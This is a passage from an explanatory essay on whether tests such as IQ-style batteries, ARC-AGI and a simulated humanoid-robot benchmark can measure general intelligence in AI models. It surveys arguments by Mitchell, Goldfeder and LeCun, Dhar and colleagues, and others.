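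Parts of this comparison favored the models. The digits stayed in a model's input while it answered, so repeating them was closer to copying than to remembering. The researchers also left out a task that requires people to arrange real blocks and the tasks that measure how quickly people work through sheets of symbols. Without the speed tasks, they could not calculate an overall IQ. The visual scores come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can have near-perfect verbal scores and very poor visual ones.

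Even so, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues cite a study by Ilić and Gignac that found a positive manifold across many language models, meaning that models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the others. Scores can correlate this way even when each model's abilities are uneven. Suppose three models score 120, 130 and 140 on verbal tests and 60, 65 and 70 on visual ones, where the human average is 100. The scores correlate perfectly, because each 10-point rise in the verbal score comes with a 5-point rise in the visual score, yet every model is far above the human average on verbal tests and far below it on visual ones. The amount of training is a likely common cause of the correlation. Larger training runs tend to improve many abilities at once, but they don't give a model the same balance of abilities as a person.

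A good score on one test can therefore help predict which of two general-purpose models will do better on another, but not how either will compare with people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, goes further and writes that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples is a word problem about picking kiwis, which some models got wrong because it included the irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. The example is dated, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

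Mitchell's argument about the tests is stronger. Exams for people are designed on the assumption, for instance, that nobody taking them has memorized thousands of books and much of the internet. When that assumption is false, a passing score no longer predicts what it would for a person. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a single-purpose network that detected skin cancer very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant spots often had a ruler in them.

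She also mentions a more radical objection. Some scholars think a language model is more like a library or a market than an individual mind, because it gives people access to what others have learned. On this view, an IQ test suits a model no better than it suits a library. But people now give these models whole tasks they would otherwise give to a person, and for that purpose it is reasonable to ask which abilities a model has and lacks.

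### Whether people are general

The battery uses a well-educated adult as its standard of generality. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, reject that standard in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking, seeing and planning, and left them poor at much else.

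Goldfeder and colleagues use chess as their main example. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player of all time, represents the most that human learning has achieved at the game, yet an ordinary computer now beats him easily. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They also cite Moravec's paradox, that walking is easy for people and hard for machines, while chess is the reverse. They argue that if people were truly general, such differences would not depend on what our ancestors needed.

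Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on this point in December 2025, before the paper appeared. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he and Elon Musk hold that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis and Musk consider a brain general in the sense that a computer is, because with enough time, memory and data it could in principle learn anything computable.

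Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, so they can learn only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks. For example, a rule that answers yes or no based on ten yes-or-no facts has to cover $2^{10}=1{,}024$ combinations of facts, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible rules, or about $1.8\times10^{308}$. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so a person could learn one only by memorizing all 1,024 answers.

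The calculation supports their claim that people are not general in an absolute sense, but no finite machine is either, and almost all of those rules are useless. A person can learn far more useful things than a chess network can, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can learn "a wide range of incredible things". Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to call that range "general". The answer matters for what AI developers should aim at, but it hardly affects the comparison between a person and a single-purpose system.

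Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for systems that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure such a system by how quickly it acquires new skills rather than by a checklist, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. By this measure, most of the single-purpose systems would do as badly as they do on the battery, because they learn nothing new after training.

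Goldfeder and colleagues also expect specialized systems to keep outperforming general ones. They argue that a system with limited resources will do better if it uses them all on one task, so developers should not expect one system to be the best at both protein folding and laundry. The evidence is mixed. Specialized networks are still much better than OpenAI's general-purpose models at predicting a protein's shape, but general-purpose models have caught up with the best dedicated translation systems. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a large model could avoid this limit if it contains specialized parts and sends each task to the right one.

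Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, object to the other half of the idea, the notion that a test can measure intelligence as such. They found that models' rankings on ARC-AGI differ from their rankings by users' preferences, and that scores on such tests say little about practical work like extracting names from a text. They propose to measure generality instead, and they start from how well a model $M$ does on average over a range of tasks:

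$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1, and $Q$ is the distribution of tasks, which gives how often each one comes up. If $Q$ covers 10,000 equally common skills and chess is one of them, a network that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else scores 0.0001. If half of the tasks are chess problems, it scores 0.5. Dhar and colleagues also want to measure how a model's success changes as tasks get harder, because one model may fail only on the easiest tasks and another with the same average only on the hardest. This approach doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but somebody still has to choose $Q$, which determines how much each task counts, as the weights do in the battery.

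Others think that AI has already reached the human level. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks wrote in the title of a 2026 *Nature* article that "the evidence is clear" that AI already has human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the article but disagree, partly because they don't accept that ability with language is enough. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither named a definition or a test.

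No test of human-level AI is generally accepted. AGI Society lists more than a dozen proposals, from holding a conversation to making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The critic Gary Marcus, who helped to write the battery, judges claims of human-level AI by another list, ten very different tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would count success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. A model could pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that AI has reached the human level means little unless the test is specified. Single-purpose systems are much easier to judge, because they would fail nearly all of the tests.

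### A robot body

The battery deliberately leaves out physical skill because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of a robot's motors and sensors. That is a sensible limit for testing thought, but a large part of what people can do involves moving around and handling things, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or tying a shoe. An AI system could therefore score 100 on the battery and still lack physical skills that most people have.

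Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this missing part in a simulation. General-purpose language models controlled a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test had ten household and light industrial tasks, and each went as follows:

1. The model practiced the task five times, in a different scene each time.
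2. Artificial Analysis kept only the notes and computer code that the model had written during practice.
3. The model then attempted the task in ten new scenes with a different room, lighting and layout. Each attempt began from a fresh copy of its files.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit for unfinished tasks, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100.

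Success rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor belt. Every model tested also walked the robot to its goal in every attempt. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. In 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

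In one task, the robot had to find the checkmating move in a chess problem, make it on the board and let go of the piece. The chess networks without search would easily find such a move, but they output only numbers and can't move the piece.

Artificial Analysis published no human results for comparison. Most adults could load a dishwasher by hand, but the model sees through one camera and moves by writing code, so comparing the two would be unfair. A person using the same controls might also struggle with the laundry. Performance depends heavily on how a model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that models from before GPT-6 mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but did much better when they supervised a separate controller that could already move the robot.

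General-purpose models are now competitive with systems built only to control robots. In November 2026, the testing company Playground placed language models first and second in its ranking of robot control, ahead of every dedicated system. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), the share of tasks in five older tests that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. The share had risen only from 17 to 25 percent over the whole previous year. Robots are still slow, though, and most of the tasks that Playground tracks on real robots remain unsolved.
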